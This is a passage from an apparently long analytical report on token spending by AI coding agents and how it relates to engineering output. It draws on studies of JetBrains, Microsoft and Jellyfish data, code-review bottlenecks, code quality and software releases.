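| All tasks solved | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Easy | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Agent tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |

The frugal employees got almost the same overall result with 55% fewer tokens. These counts leave out cached input and the employee's own tokens, so they aren't comparable with the millions of tokens per problem in the study by Bai and colleagues. On three other benchmarks, one of short programs and two of mathematics problems, the frugal group solved 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points more of the problems with 13% to 46% fewer tokens.

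On the hard tasks, however, which would take a human engineer at least an hour, the frugal group did worse. There were only five such tasks. In a comparison limited to matching pairs of runs, the frugal group's success rate was 16.7 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 24.5 points lower to no difference. The evidence is thin, but the records of how the runs ended suggest that the loss is real. Frugal employees accepted a repair in 32 of their 92 hard runs, and 18 of those 32 repairs were wrong. The employees who wanted tokens never accepted a repair on a hard task, so they could not make this mistake.

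Early acceptance may not explain the whole gap. Another 46 of the frugal runs reached a limit of 50 agent steps, and only six of those succeeded. In the other group, 18 runs reached the limit, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

Extra work was wasted in one pair of runs on xarray, a Python library for labelled data, and useful in another. In the first pair, both agents' first repairs were already correct. The frugal employee accepted the repair at 7,696 tokens, while the employee who wanted tokens kept asking for tests and documentation and finished with an equally correct repair at 33,602. In the second pair, both first repairs were faulty. The employee who wanted tokens asked whether existing code would still work, and the agent's next repair passed, at a total of 30,901 tokens. The frugal employee said the faulty repair looked good and stopped at 4,456.

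Xu and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how common each situation was. Across 310 matched pairs, 19.7% of the runs with token-maximizing employees continued after the agent had produced its final correct repair, compared with 3.5% of the runs with frugal employees. Only 5.6% of the tokens in the token-maximizing runs came after that point. These figures leave out a lot of waste because they count only what happened after the last version of a repair. In the first xarray pair, the agent produced four correct versions, and the figures exclude all its work between the first and the fourth.

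In a longer test on other tasks, both models could write themselves rules based on earlier results. The frugal pairs solved 63.0% of the tasks and the others 55.8%, and the frugal agents used about a third of the tokens. The researchers also simulated two firms, each with 12 employees, that replaced their three lowest-ranked employees after every period. The firm that ranked employees by token use lost an average of $13,242 a period, while the firm that ranked them mainly by verified results per dollar made $2,605.

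The size of that loss depends heavily on the assumption that working time can be estimated partly from how many tokens the employee model used. This automatically made a talkative employee expensive, because almost all the simulated costs were wages. At the paper's prices, even an attempt that used 300,000 tokens would cost at most $0.33. Real supervision does take time, though, and an employee who spends an hour asking for needless changes may well cost more than the tokens.

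The main limit of the study is that the employees were language models following instructions about how to behave. When the models received only the goal, with no instructions on when to continue or stop, both groups solved 37.5% of the tasks, and their token use differed by only about 4%. The simulation therefore shows the effects of supervising an agent wastefully or frugally, but not whether a leaderboard would make a person do either. The tasks were also benchmark problems with definite right answers, whereas a good employee may ask for documentation or a clearer design for reasons that no test would detect.

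### When to continue

Xu and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether more work is worthwhile. If an agent solves Y tasks at a cost of C, and further work would solve ΔY more at an additional cost of ΔC, it should continue only if

ΔY / ΔC > Y / C

The added success per dollar must exceed the average so far. This is the same comparison as in the definition of tokenmaxxing, but it uses dollars instead of tokens and is used to make a decision rather than describe a trend.

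Suppose an agent has spent $20 on 100 bugs and fixed 40 of them, or two per dollar. Another round of checking would cost $5. If that round would fix 15 more bugs, or three per dollar, the agent should continue. If it would fix only five, or one per dollar, then under the rule the agent should stop, because the overall average would fall from 2 to 1.8 bugs per dollar.

But if each fix is worth $10 to the company, stopping in the second case gives up $50 of fixes to save $5. The rule makes sense for a company with a fixed budget and an endless supply of similar bugs, because the same $5 would fix ten bugs elsewhere. A company with only these 100 bugs should continue as long as the extra fixes are worth more than they cost.

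The simulation's hard tasks show how strict the rule is. The paper doesn't give separate token counts for them, but across all tasks the employees who wanted tokens used 2.24 times as many as the frugal ones. If that ratio also held for the hard tasks, and cost rose in line with tokens, the longer runs would have had to solve 56% of them to satisfy the rule, but they solved only 39.8%. By this standard the frugal employees were right to stop early. However, longer work would have solved about 15 more of every 100 hard tasks, and a company whose customers were waiting for those repairs would probably have preferred it.

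Either way, someone has to estimate what the next round will achieve before paying for it. The frugal employees in the two xarray pairs could not tell from the agent's reply whether the repair was correct. A test that ran existing code against the new version would have shown them, and it would probably have used far fewer tokens than the 26,000-token difference between the two runs in the second pair.

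## How much more code heavy spending produces

Engineers who use more tokens produce more code, but not in proportion. In studies that recorded both, ten times the token spending was usually associated with about 30% to 40% more finished code changes. Starting to use an AI tool was associated with gains almost as large, which suggests that engineers get much more from their first tokens than from later ones.

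### Commits, pull requests and elasticity

Researchers mostly measure an engineer's output by counting commits or pull requests. A commit is a saved change to code, which could be a corrected typo or a new feature. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before someone merges it into the main code or rejects it. Neither count reflects how difficult the work was, how well the code runs or whether customers wanted it.

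The elasticity of output on spend is the percentage change in output that goes with a 1% change in token spend. If the elasticity e is the same at every level of spending, then

output ratio = (spend ratio)^e

With an elasticity of 1, an engineer who uses twice as many tokens makes twice as many commits. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling tokens produces 41% more commits, because 2^0.5 is 1.41. With an elasticity of 0, the extra tokens add no commits. At any elasticity below 1, the average number of tokens per commit rises with use, even if every token goes to something useful.

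### Five weeks at JetBrains

In the most direct measurement, Agarwal and colleagues matched the tokens that 404 JetBrains engineers used in coding agents with the commits those engineers made from June 29 to August 2, 2026. The company logs every call its coding agents make, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports. JetBrains had set no target for token use, so engineers had one less reason to inflate it.

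Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual, an elasticity of 0.13. At that rate, an engineer who normally uses 100 million tokens and makes eight commits a week would make between eight and nine with 200 million tokens, and about 11 with a billion. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.32, so doubling token use could be associated with 2% to 25% more commits.

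In the other direction, a week with twice the usual commits had about 20% more tokens, an elasticity of 0.26. This does not mean that 20% more tokens produce twice as many commits, because the estimate can be reversed that way only when two quantities move closely together, and here they barely do. A stubborn bug can use up a week's tokens and end in one commit, while a run of routine fixes may produce ten commits with few tokens.

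Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th, depending on the group. A manager who sees only the token count therefore learns very little about how much code someone committed.

The token count depended much more on who the engineer was, which accounted for 79% of the variation across people and weeks. The heaviest users were mostly the same people throughout, and their jobs and teams did not help predict who they were. Larridin, a vendor that tracks companies' AI use, found that engineers it classes as deeply "AI-native" shipped about twice as much as partial adopters at equal spending. Larridin does not disclose how many engineers are in each group, so this difference is hard to assess.

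Another 178 JetBrains engineers had no recorded agent use. In the seven weeks before the study, they made a median of 65 commits, compared with 52 for the agent users. There is no sign that the 178 were less productive, though the gap may be chance and some of them may have used AI tools that the company doesn't log.

Commit counts are a noisy measure of work, which can hide a real relationship. When the researchers used lines of changed code to correct for this, the elasticity of tokens on commits rose from 0.26 to 0.48, still well short of 1. A week seems long enough to match tokens with the commits they helped produce, because the two were most closely related on the same day and unrelated after about four working days. Five weeks is too short, though, to capture research that produces results months later.

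### Comparing an engineer's own weeks

The 10% figure comes from comparing each engineer's heavy weeks with the same engineer's lighter ones. Comparing different engineers gives a similar number, but it is harder to interpret because they may have had different jobs. Engineers who used twice as many tokens as their colleagues made about 8% more commits, an elasticity of 0.11. But a developer who writes code all week will probably use more tokens and make more commits than a team lead who writes code only on Fridays, even if agents help neither of them.

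Comparing the developer's own weeks removes this problem, because the developer's job, skill and habits stay much the same from week to week. But hours and task difficulty still vary. Before a deadline, the developer may work 60 hours, which raises both tokens and commits and makes the tokens look more productive than they are. In a week with a difficult bug, the developer uses more tokens and makes fewer commits, so the tokens look less productive than they are.

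Agarwal and colleagues did not run an experiment that gave randomly chosen engineers larger token budgets, so they cannot prove that using more tokens raises output. Even that experiment might not predict the effect of a leaderboard, because engineers chasing a target may use the extra tokens only to raise their totals. If so, a target that doubled token use would raise output by less than 10%.

### Microsoft's two studies

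Microsoft's researchers had far more engineers to study but measured how often they used AI rather than how many tokens they used. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot in a code editor, meaning the suggestions it made, the suggestions the engineer accepted and the prompts the engineer wrote. They then compared each engineer's weeks of use with the same engineer's weeks without any:

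| Copilot interactions in the week | All pull requests | Pull requests touching seven or more files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | +21% | +11% |
| 42 to 164 | +39% | +47% |
| 165 or more | +41% | +70% |

These gains are for weeks in which engineers spent the same amount of time in code editors and web browsers, so longer working hours should not explain them. Using Copilot in Word or Teams did not predict more pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI wasn't the cause. An engineer's Copilot use was associated with only 1% to 2% more pull requests from teammates, so a shared deadline is an unlikely explanation. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy use, so they had not given up reviewing to write more code.

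Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out easier tasks or bursts of motivation as explanations. Another problem is that Copilot makes suggestions automatically as someone types, so a high count partly reflects how much code the engineer typed that week. Controlling for time in the editor may not fully correct for that.

The second study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), examined Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two AI agents that engineers control by typing commands. The researchers used the output of engineers who never tried either tool to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the tools. From January 5 to April 29, 2026, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March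 and April, a difference small enough to be noise. To check the method, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October and found a change of −1.1%, close to the zero expected if the method works.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Some of that rise may come from working more days, since an engineer who takes two days off has fewer days to use an agent and less time to finish work. Heilman and colleagues left out weeks with less than ten hours of computer activity, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe no such exclusion and do not control for time spent coding.

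All the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The agent study found a gain of 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code, although developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code at the time. The researchers disclose their conflict of interest and suggest that the gains differed because engineers used the two tools for different work, or because Copilot CLI better suited Microsoft's way of working. Microsoft also had its dashboard of heavy token users at the time. Any padding of token use would have added days of use without adding pull requests, so it probably made the measured gains smaller.

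Microsoft's gains of 24% and 41% can be consistent with JetBrains' 10% for a doubling, because Microsoft's figures mostly compare use with no use, while the JetBrains figure compares more use with less. Heilman and colleagues' table provides a rough check. From the lowest level of use to the highest, interactions rose at least fourfold (from at most 41 to at least 165), while pull requests rose 16% (1.405/1.21). That works out to at most 28% more pull requests for ten times the interactions, close to the JetBrains result. Counting pull requests may understate the gain from heavy use, though, because the number of large ones was still rising.

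### What Jellyfish found

Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) draws on data from 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Jellyfish sells software that engineering managers use to track AI adoption, costs and output, so it benefits when companies worry about those costs. At published prices for Claude, the median developer used about $52 of tokens a month, and a developer at the 90th percentile used $691. Over the quarter, the fifth of developers who spent least used about $3 of tokens each and merged 11 pull requests, while the fifth who spent most used $1,822 each and merged 23.

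WorkOS summarizes this finding as the top tenth of engineers being twice as productive as the median and using ten times the tokens, but the tenfold figure is for tokens per pull request, which rise from 7 million to 69 million. An engineer who merges twice as many pull requests and uses ten times as many tokens on each uses about 20 times as many in total.

In its report on the first half of 2026, Jellyfish calculated how many more merged pull requests accompanied each additional million tokens among users of the coding tool Cursor at 324 companies. The first 0.7 million tokens were associated with almost 11 merged pull requests per million, and every later increase with well under one per million. When users were grouped by token use, one of the middle groups used more tokens than another but merged slightly fewer pull requests.

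Those first tokens probably didn't cause the whole increase. Jellyfish compared different people, and the lightest users may include managers and others who write little code with or without AI. The same report found that developers who put twice as much effort into instruction files for their agents had about 29% more pull requests. That is a larger gain than JetBrains engineers had from doubling their tokens, but it also comes from comparing developers who may differ in other ways.

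### Ten times the spending

These results are easier to compare when each is expressed as the additional output that goes with ten times the spend. For JetBrains, the output multiplier is 10 raised to the power of the elasticity. For the same engineer, ten times the spend goes with 35% more commits (10^0.13 = 1.35), with a 95% interval of 7% to 109%.

In Jellyfish's data, weekly pull requests rose 2.79-fold from the lowest tenth of users to the highest, from 0.77 to 2.15. The cost per pull request rose 319-fold, from $0.28 to $89.32. Total spend is the number of pull requests multiplied by the cost of each, so it rose 891-fold. The elasticity is therefore log(2.79)/log(891) = 0.151. Since 10^0.151 = 1.42, ten times the spending corresponds to 42% more pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues put the increase at about 40%.

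| Comparison | Spend ratio | Output ratio | More output with ten times the spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One JetBrains engineer's weeks | 2 | 1.094 | 35% |
| Different JetBrains engineers | 2 | 1.079 | 29% |
| Jellyfish, lowest and highest tenth | 891 | 2.79 | 42% |
| Jellyfish, lowest and highest fifth | 607 | 2.09 | 30% |
| Jellyfish, median and highest tenth | about 20 | about 2 | about 70% |

The last row uses tokens instead of dollars and starts from the median developer. Its higher figure may mean that people who already use agents a lot get more from a proportional increase. Data from JetBrains also hints at this: the correlation between an engineer's weekly tokens and commits was 0.37 among the heaviest users and 0.01 among the lightest. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that at a company that ordered its engineers to double their output, ten times the spending was associated with at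 most 76% more output.

Growth over time gives a roughly similar answer. DX (2026), which sells measurements of developers' work, reports that median weekly pull requests per engineer rose 37% over four quarters, from 1.42 to 1.94. Jellyfish found that the median user's monthly AI cost at a typical company rose from $5 to $81 in the ten months to May. Together, these figures imply about 29% more output for each tenfold increase in spending. This is only a rough check because the two sources cover different companies and periods.

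With an elasticity this low, each further gain takes many more tokens than the last. At 0.13, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raises output by 35%, and raising it another 35% takes 90 million more tokens. This is why Jellyfish could find almost no additional pull requests per million tokens among heavy users, even though heavy users merged the most.

Anthropic's engineers appear to be an exception. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree.

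The JetBrains figure clearly can't explain what happened at Anthropic, because with an elasticity of 0.13, producing eight times as much code would take about 9 million times as many tokens. The figure describes engineers using more or less of the same tools over a few weeks, whereas Anthropic's comparison covers several years in which the models improved enormously and people changed how they worked. The JetBrains figure should be more useful to a company deciding whether to raise next month's token budget, but it isn't a reliable basis for planning for much better models.

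### Why cost per pull request misleads

Some vendors divide a company's token bill by its merged pull requests and present the result as a measure of return. This overstates the return from light use because it also counts code written by hand. Jellyfish's lightest users spent only $0.28 on tokens per pull request, but at $3 of tokens in three months, they must have written nearly all of their code without an agent.

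The average cost per pull request can hide how much the additional output costs. The heaviest fifth of users in Jellyfish's data spent an average of $79 per pull request ($1,822 for 23). Compared with the lightest fifth, they spent $1,819 more and merged 12 more pull requests, or about $152 for each additional one. Nobody has shown that the tokens caused the difference, but if they did, $152 is the figure to compare with what a pull request is worth.

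Tokens per commit changes for reasons unrelated to how well anyone uses an agent. When engineers at JetBrains made twice their usual number of commits in a week, they used about 1.2 times their usual tokens, so their tokens per commit fell by 40% (1.2/2 = 0.6) and they looked much more efficient. A new model can raise the ratio. Engineers who did all their agent work on a model that arrived during the study used 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. Rankings of the worst performers are also unreliable. Of the 34 engineers with the most tokens per commit in one set of weeks, only 17 were still in that group in the other weeks.

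Weave tries to improve on counting pull requests by using a model to estimate how long an expert engineer would need for each one, according to the company's comments on Product Hunt. If the estimates are accurate, this should stop people from raising their scores by splitting work into smaller pull requests.

Agarwal and colleagues cite Weave's finding that merged output per dollar spent on tokens fell by about 70% between January and September 2026. Weave has an interest in alarming numbers because it sells measurements of engineers' output and AI returns, as well as software that sends prompts to cheaper models. When Weave (2026) announced $13.5 million of new funding in July, it said it had built its product "to kill tokenmaxxing".

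Even if the 70% figure is right, waste need not have increased, because output per dollar could fall that much while every token is still useful. With the JetBrains elasticity, a company that quadruples its spend gets about 20% more output. Its output per dollar is then 1.2/4 = 0.3 of the earlier level, a fall of about 70%.

But the additional spending would not necessarily be worthwhile. When elasticity is constant, the output from the last dollar equals the average output per dollar multiplied by the elasticity, so at 0.13 the last dollar produces only 13% of the average. A company that looks only at its average return could keep raising its budget well after the additional spending has stopped paying for itself.

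### Tokens that don't lead to commits

Much of the agent use at JetBrains had no clear connection with commits. Agarwal and colleagues could not see what each token was for, so they estimated a range. At the low end, weeks in which an engineer committed nothing accounted for 4% of all tokens. For the high end, they fitted a curve relating tokens to commits and used it to estimate how many tokens each engineer would use in a week with no commits. Summed over all weeks, this came to about two fifths of the total.

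The estimated share of tokens unconnected with output depends on the shape of the curve. The two versions that fitted best gave 39% and 42%. A simpler version gave 89%, but it fitted the weeks without commits badly. Both of the lower figures are upper limits, because they include the fixed cost of using an agent, tokens that helped engineers with code they wrote by hand, and work on other repositories, code review and design.

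So two fifths is not an estimate of waste. It isn't a strict upper limit either, because tokens used on failed repairs can count as connected with the commit that eventually resulted. It is about half of the 80% that George Sivulka said do nothing.

For the heaviest third of users, 36% of tokens were not connected to commits, compared with about half for everyone else. Because this group used 79% of all tokens, it still accounted for most of the unconnected ones. A spending cap on heavy users would cut some of this use, but it would also cut tokens used to produce finished code.

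In weeks with unexpectedly high token use, about 31% of agent calls came from sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in the same engineers' other weeks. Some of the extra tokens therefore probably went to rereading old context. Bug fixes did not increase in the week after a high-use week, which is weak evidence that the agents hadn't been producing unusually bad code.

Jellyfish suggests three reasons why more tokens stop producing more pull requests. Some companies reward people for using tokens, groups of agents need extra tokens to coordinate, and a growing share of the work consists of prototypes and exploration. A prototype that leads a team to drop a bad idea never becomes a pull request, but it may be worth more than many of them.

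An anonymous JetBrains survey supports the last explanation. Of its 412 respondents, 184 in technical jobs evaluated one or both of the company's two main coding agents. In 89% of the evaluations with an answer, they had used the agent in the past week for something other than coding, most often data analysis, brainstorming or research, while 63% mentioned coding. One respondent wrote, "I can try things that I was scared to try". In answer to another question, 59% said the week's value was in experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible results.

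Some of the tokens were probably wasted. When asked how they had lost time, 49% of the respondents who gave a substantive answer described wrong or poor output, including fixes that looked plausible but did not work. A token count includes these failures along with useful research.

### Hours saved and hours lost

In 91% of the survey evaluations, respondents said the agent had saved them time that week, and the median saving was 10 hours. If someone works 40 hours and saves 10, the week's work would have taken 50 hours without the agent, so output is 25% higher. This is close to Microsoft's 24% gain in pull requests, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because much of the time JetBrains employees reported saving was on work unrelated to code.

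The 10 hours are not all free time, either. In 58% of the evaluations, the agent had let the respondent do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. These respondents reported saving a median of 12 hours, compared with 4 for the rest. If an agent finishes a nine-hour task in one hour, the engineer may report saving eight hours. But if nobody would have done the task without the agent, the engineer has spent an extra hour.

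Self-reports can also be badly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomized trial of early-2025 tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought they had been faster. Today's agents are far better, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. DX reports a smaller saving for heavy users, a little over six hours a week. Only about one in six JetBrains employees answered the survey, although the invitation encouraged sceptics to take part.

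Handling AI-generated work from colleagues uses up some of the time that agents save. Of the 299 people who answered a question about this, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. That is much less than the time respondents said they had saved, and some of the suspicions may have been mistaken. Team leads were more likely to have dealt with such material (73%, compared with 50% of other staff), but they did not report more benefit from AI.

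## What happens between written code and a released product

AI tools have increased the amount of code far more than the number of finished products. In the largest study to follow developers from writing code to releasing it, the tools raised coding activity by up to 180% and releases by about 30%, but total use of new apps did not increase. Much of the gain seems to be lost in the work people still do after the code is written, especially reviewing it. The evidence on whether the code has become worse is mixed.

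### Writing code three times faster

Writing and testing code takes roughly 25% to 35% of the time needed to produce software, according to a Bain analysis cited in *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*. The rest goes to requirements, review, debugging, meetings and documentation.

Suppose a change takes ten working days from request to release. The team spends two days agreeing on what to build, three writing and testing it, three getting it through review, and two correcting and releasing it. If an agent makes writing and testing three times as fast, that stage takes one day and the whole process takes eight, a saving of 20%. If writing and testing took no time at all, the process would still take seven days, a saving of 30%.

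This assumes that review takes no longer than before, which may be optimistic. Suppose a team used to write 10 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 12. With an agent, it writes 30. It can merge only 12, so its output rises by 20% and the queue grows by 18 changes a week. After four weeks, 72 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks, much longer than it would have without the agent. The team then has to write less, find more reviewers or let some changes through with less scrutiny.

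### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set a target for output instead of token use. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

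Early adopters were already producing far more pull requests than their colleagues, so He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they first used Cursor or Claude Code. They used 113 developers with no recorded use of either tool to estimate how output would have changed without the tools. If those 113 opened 10% more pull requests in a given month and a new AI user opened 25% more, the estimated gain from AI would be about 14% (1.25/1.10).

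Adopters' output was not already rising before they started, which supports the comparison. The method cannot rule out that some people started working differently in the same month for another reason. About a third of the 113 also had at least one pull request the company labelled as AI-written, so the comparison may understate the effect of AI.

The company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month after the order. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Very little changed when the order came out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew with use. By April 2026, the estimated gain was 46%.

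The rest of the doubling occurred in early 2026 among both AI users and non-users. It could have come from AI reviewers and other tools missing from the logs, or from something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, since two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

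The gains were also uneven. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may not have caused the larger gains, since productive people may find more for an agent to do. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the gain in older ones could be due to chance.

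There is little sign that developers inflated the number of merged pull requests by splitting work into smaller pieces, though this is easy to do. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. The number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number of pull requests, and developers were active on only about one more day a month. These checks make it unlikely that developers gamed the count, but they don't show whether customers wanted the additional features.

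Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. At that rate, each tenfold increase in spending came with about 50% more pull requests. The JetBrains study's figure of at most 76% seems to be for the same company, but it is based on output growth since early 2025, before the spending records begin. If the tokens caused all of the increase since July, each additional pull request cost about $45 in tokens.

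He and colleagues regard these amounts as a lower limit because they leave out Cursor. But the company used Cursor in July 2025 and had dropped it by April 2026, so including it would raise only the starting amount. Total spending on the two tools therefore grew less than 20-fold. The amounts also leave out in-house agents, which arrived near the end of the period. Including them would make the growth larger.

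He and colleagues consider this company a favourable case and treat its gain as an upper limit for the industry. The company paid for AI tools with no limit on tokens, encouraged experiments and had many new repositories. A bank with 20-year-old code and a monthly cap should probably expect a smaller gain.

### Review as the slow stage

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by handing review to AI:

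| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211. But the number without one rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. Much of the additional human review was approval without comment. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

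Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, nine out of ten merged pull requests with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delivery times recovered only because more changes skipped this kind of review. The company measures success by counting merged pull requests, which doesn't capture slower or skipped reviews.

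Meta has a similar problem. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over a year, the number of diffs (Meta's name for pull requests) per developer rose by 51% and the lines of code in each diff rose by 106%, so each developer produced about three times as many lines. The share of diffs that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

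*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in that result. A result less favorable to AI review is that 47% worked at organizations where coding agents review their own code. An agent that misunderstood the task while writing the code may well repeat the misunderstanding when reviewing it.

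*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. AI review may still help, since the teams with the longest queues may be the most likely to try it. Developers found it more useful when the company set aside time and people for review, when authors checked their code more before asking for a review, and when reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

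Economists have since studied the same bottleneck with far more data. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) describes a November paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard that covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff had argued that developers now produce code faster than anyone can read it. He thinks the paper supports this but disproves another of his claims.

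### Whether the code gets worse

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. It should have risen if weaker review were letting many more bad changes through. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

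These measures would miss faulty changes that a team repairs without reverting them, and designs that make future work harder but may cause no visible failure for years. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Some of the additional fixes may be repairs to faulty new code, but developers may also have been clearing old bugs that nobody previously had time for, and AI tools write titles that make fixes easier to identify. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

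Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports much worse results. Faros sells software that tracks how engineering teams work, and the report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers on its platform. Its most striking number is an 861% increase in code churn, which sounds as though companies were throwing away nearly ten times as much of their code.

Faros calculates churn by dividing the lines a team deletes from its merged code in a quarter by the lines it adds. It then compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. If a team used to delete 5 lines for every 100 it added, an 861% increase would mean it now deletes 48.

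But Faros doesn't know how old the deleted lines are. A team that has an agent replace a ten-year-old system will delete a lot of code, and that may be what the company wanted. Faros acknowledges that its data fit this explanation as well as they fit hurried rework of bad AI code, so the 861% figure doesn't measure how much AI code was discarded.

Two of its other figures are hard to reconcile. Faros reports 243% more production incidents per pull request but only 58% more incidents a month. Both could be true of the same teams only if they merged less than half as many pull requests as before (1.58/3.43 = 0.46), yet Faros says developers merged 16% more. The figures may come from different groups of teams, or a few teams with extreme changes may dominate the average. A 58% rise in incidents with 16% more pull requests would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request, far below the reported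 243%.

Bugs rose by 54% per developer and 29% per pull request, which implies about 20% more pull requests per developer. The average pull request also grew by 51%, so the number of bugs per changed line may have fallen by around 15%. Users still encounter more bugs in total.

Faros also has no comparison group of teams that didn't adopt AI. Adoption mostly rose over time, so its method largely compares earlier quarters with later ones and attributes everything that changed to AI. It reports only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so a quality measure that stayed flat would not appear. Faros advises companies to give agents better instructions and automatic checks and to measure the results, and it sells tools for measuring them. Its findings aren't all negative, since developers completed 66% more "epics", or large features.

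The study by He and colleagues uses a better method than Faros does, but it covers only one company and measures quality coarsely. Faros covers many companies, but its method is weak. Both sets of results are compatible with a moderate increase in bugs that teams mostly fix as they go. Google Cloud reports a similar pattern in DORA's 2025 survey, where greater use of AI went with higher output but less stable delivery.

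A Meta engineer interviewed by The Pragmatic Engineer blamed outages on careless AI-written code. This is much weaker evidence. The engineer may be right, but careless people also caused outages before AI. Without a count of incidents before and after the leaderboard, nobody can tell whether tokenmaxxing made outages more common.

### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further than He and colleagues could. They combined public records from GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on Copilot use. Their sample includes more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might be using AI without it showing in the data.

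The study covers successive generations of tools. Autocomplete, which spread in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. The agents of 2025 can edit many files while the developer supervises, or work alone and return a finished pull request. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with totals from unrounded figures:

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
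|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The well-known 180% increase in commits is a sum of estimates from different people, since the autocomplete users started using it in 2022 and the agent users started using them in 2025. Each estimate averages individual percentages, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as a 200% gain. For the most active quarter of developers, the three increases in commits were 21%, 62% and 7%, or 90% in total, which is probably closer to what a company would see among its full-time programmers.

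Activity bias is another concern, because people often adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues examined developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. The adopters' commits rose 23% in the long run. Docker may have helped them, but even if the whole increase was bias, it is much smaller than the 109% increase for supervised agents.

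The release figure is less certain than the commit figure. It covers only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, which leaves 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the sample. Claude Code users made 29% more releases than before, and Codex users made almost no more.

### Why so little reaches a release

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as checking, coordinating and deciding what belongs together. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and the human work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

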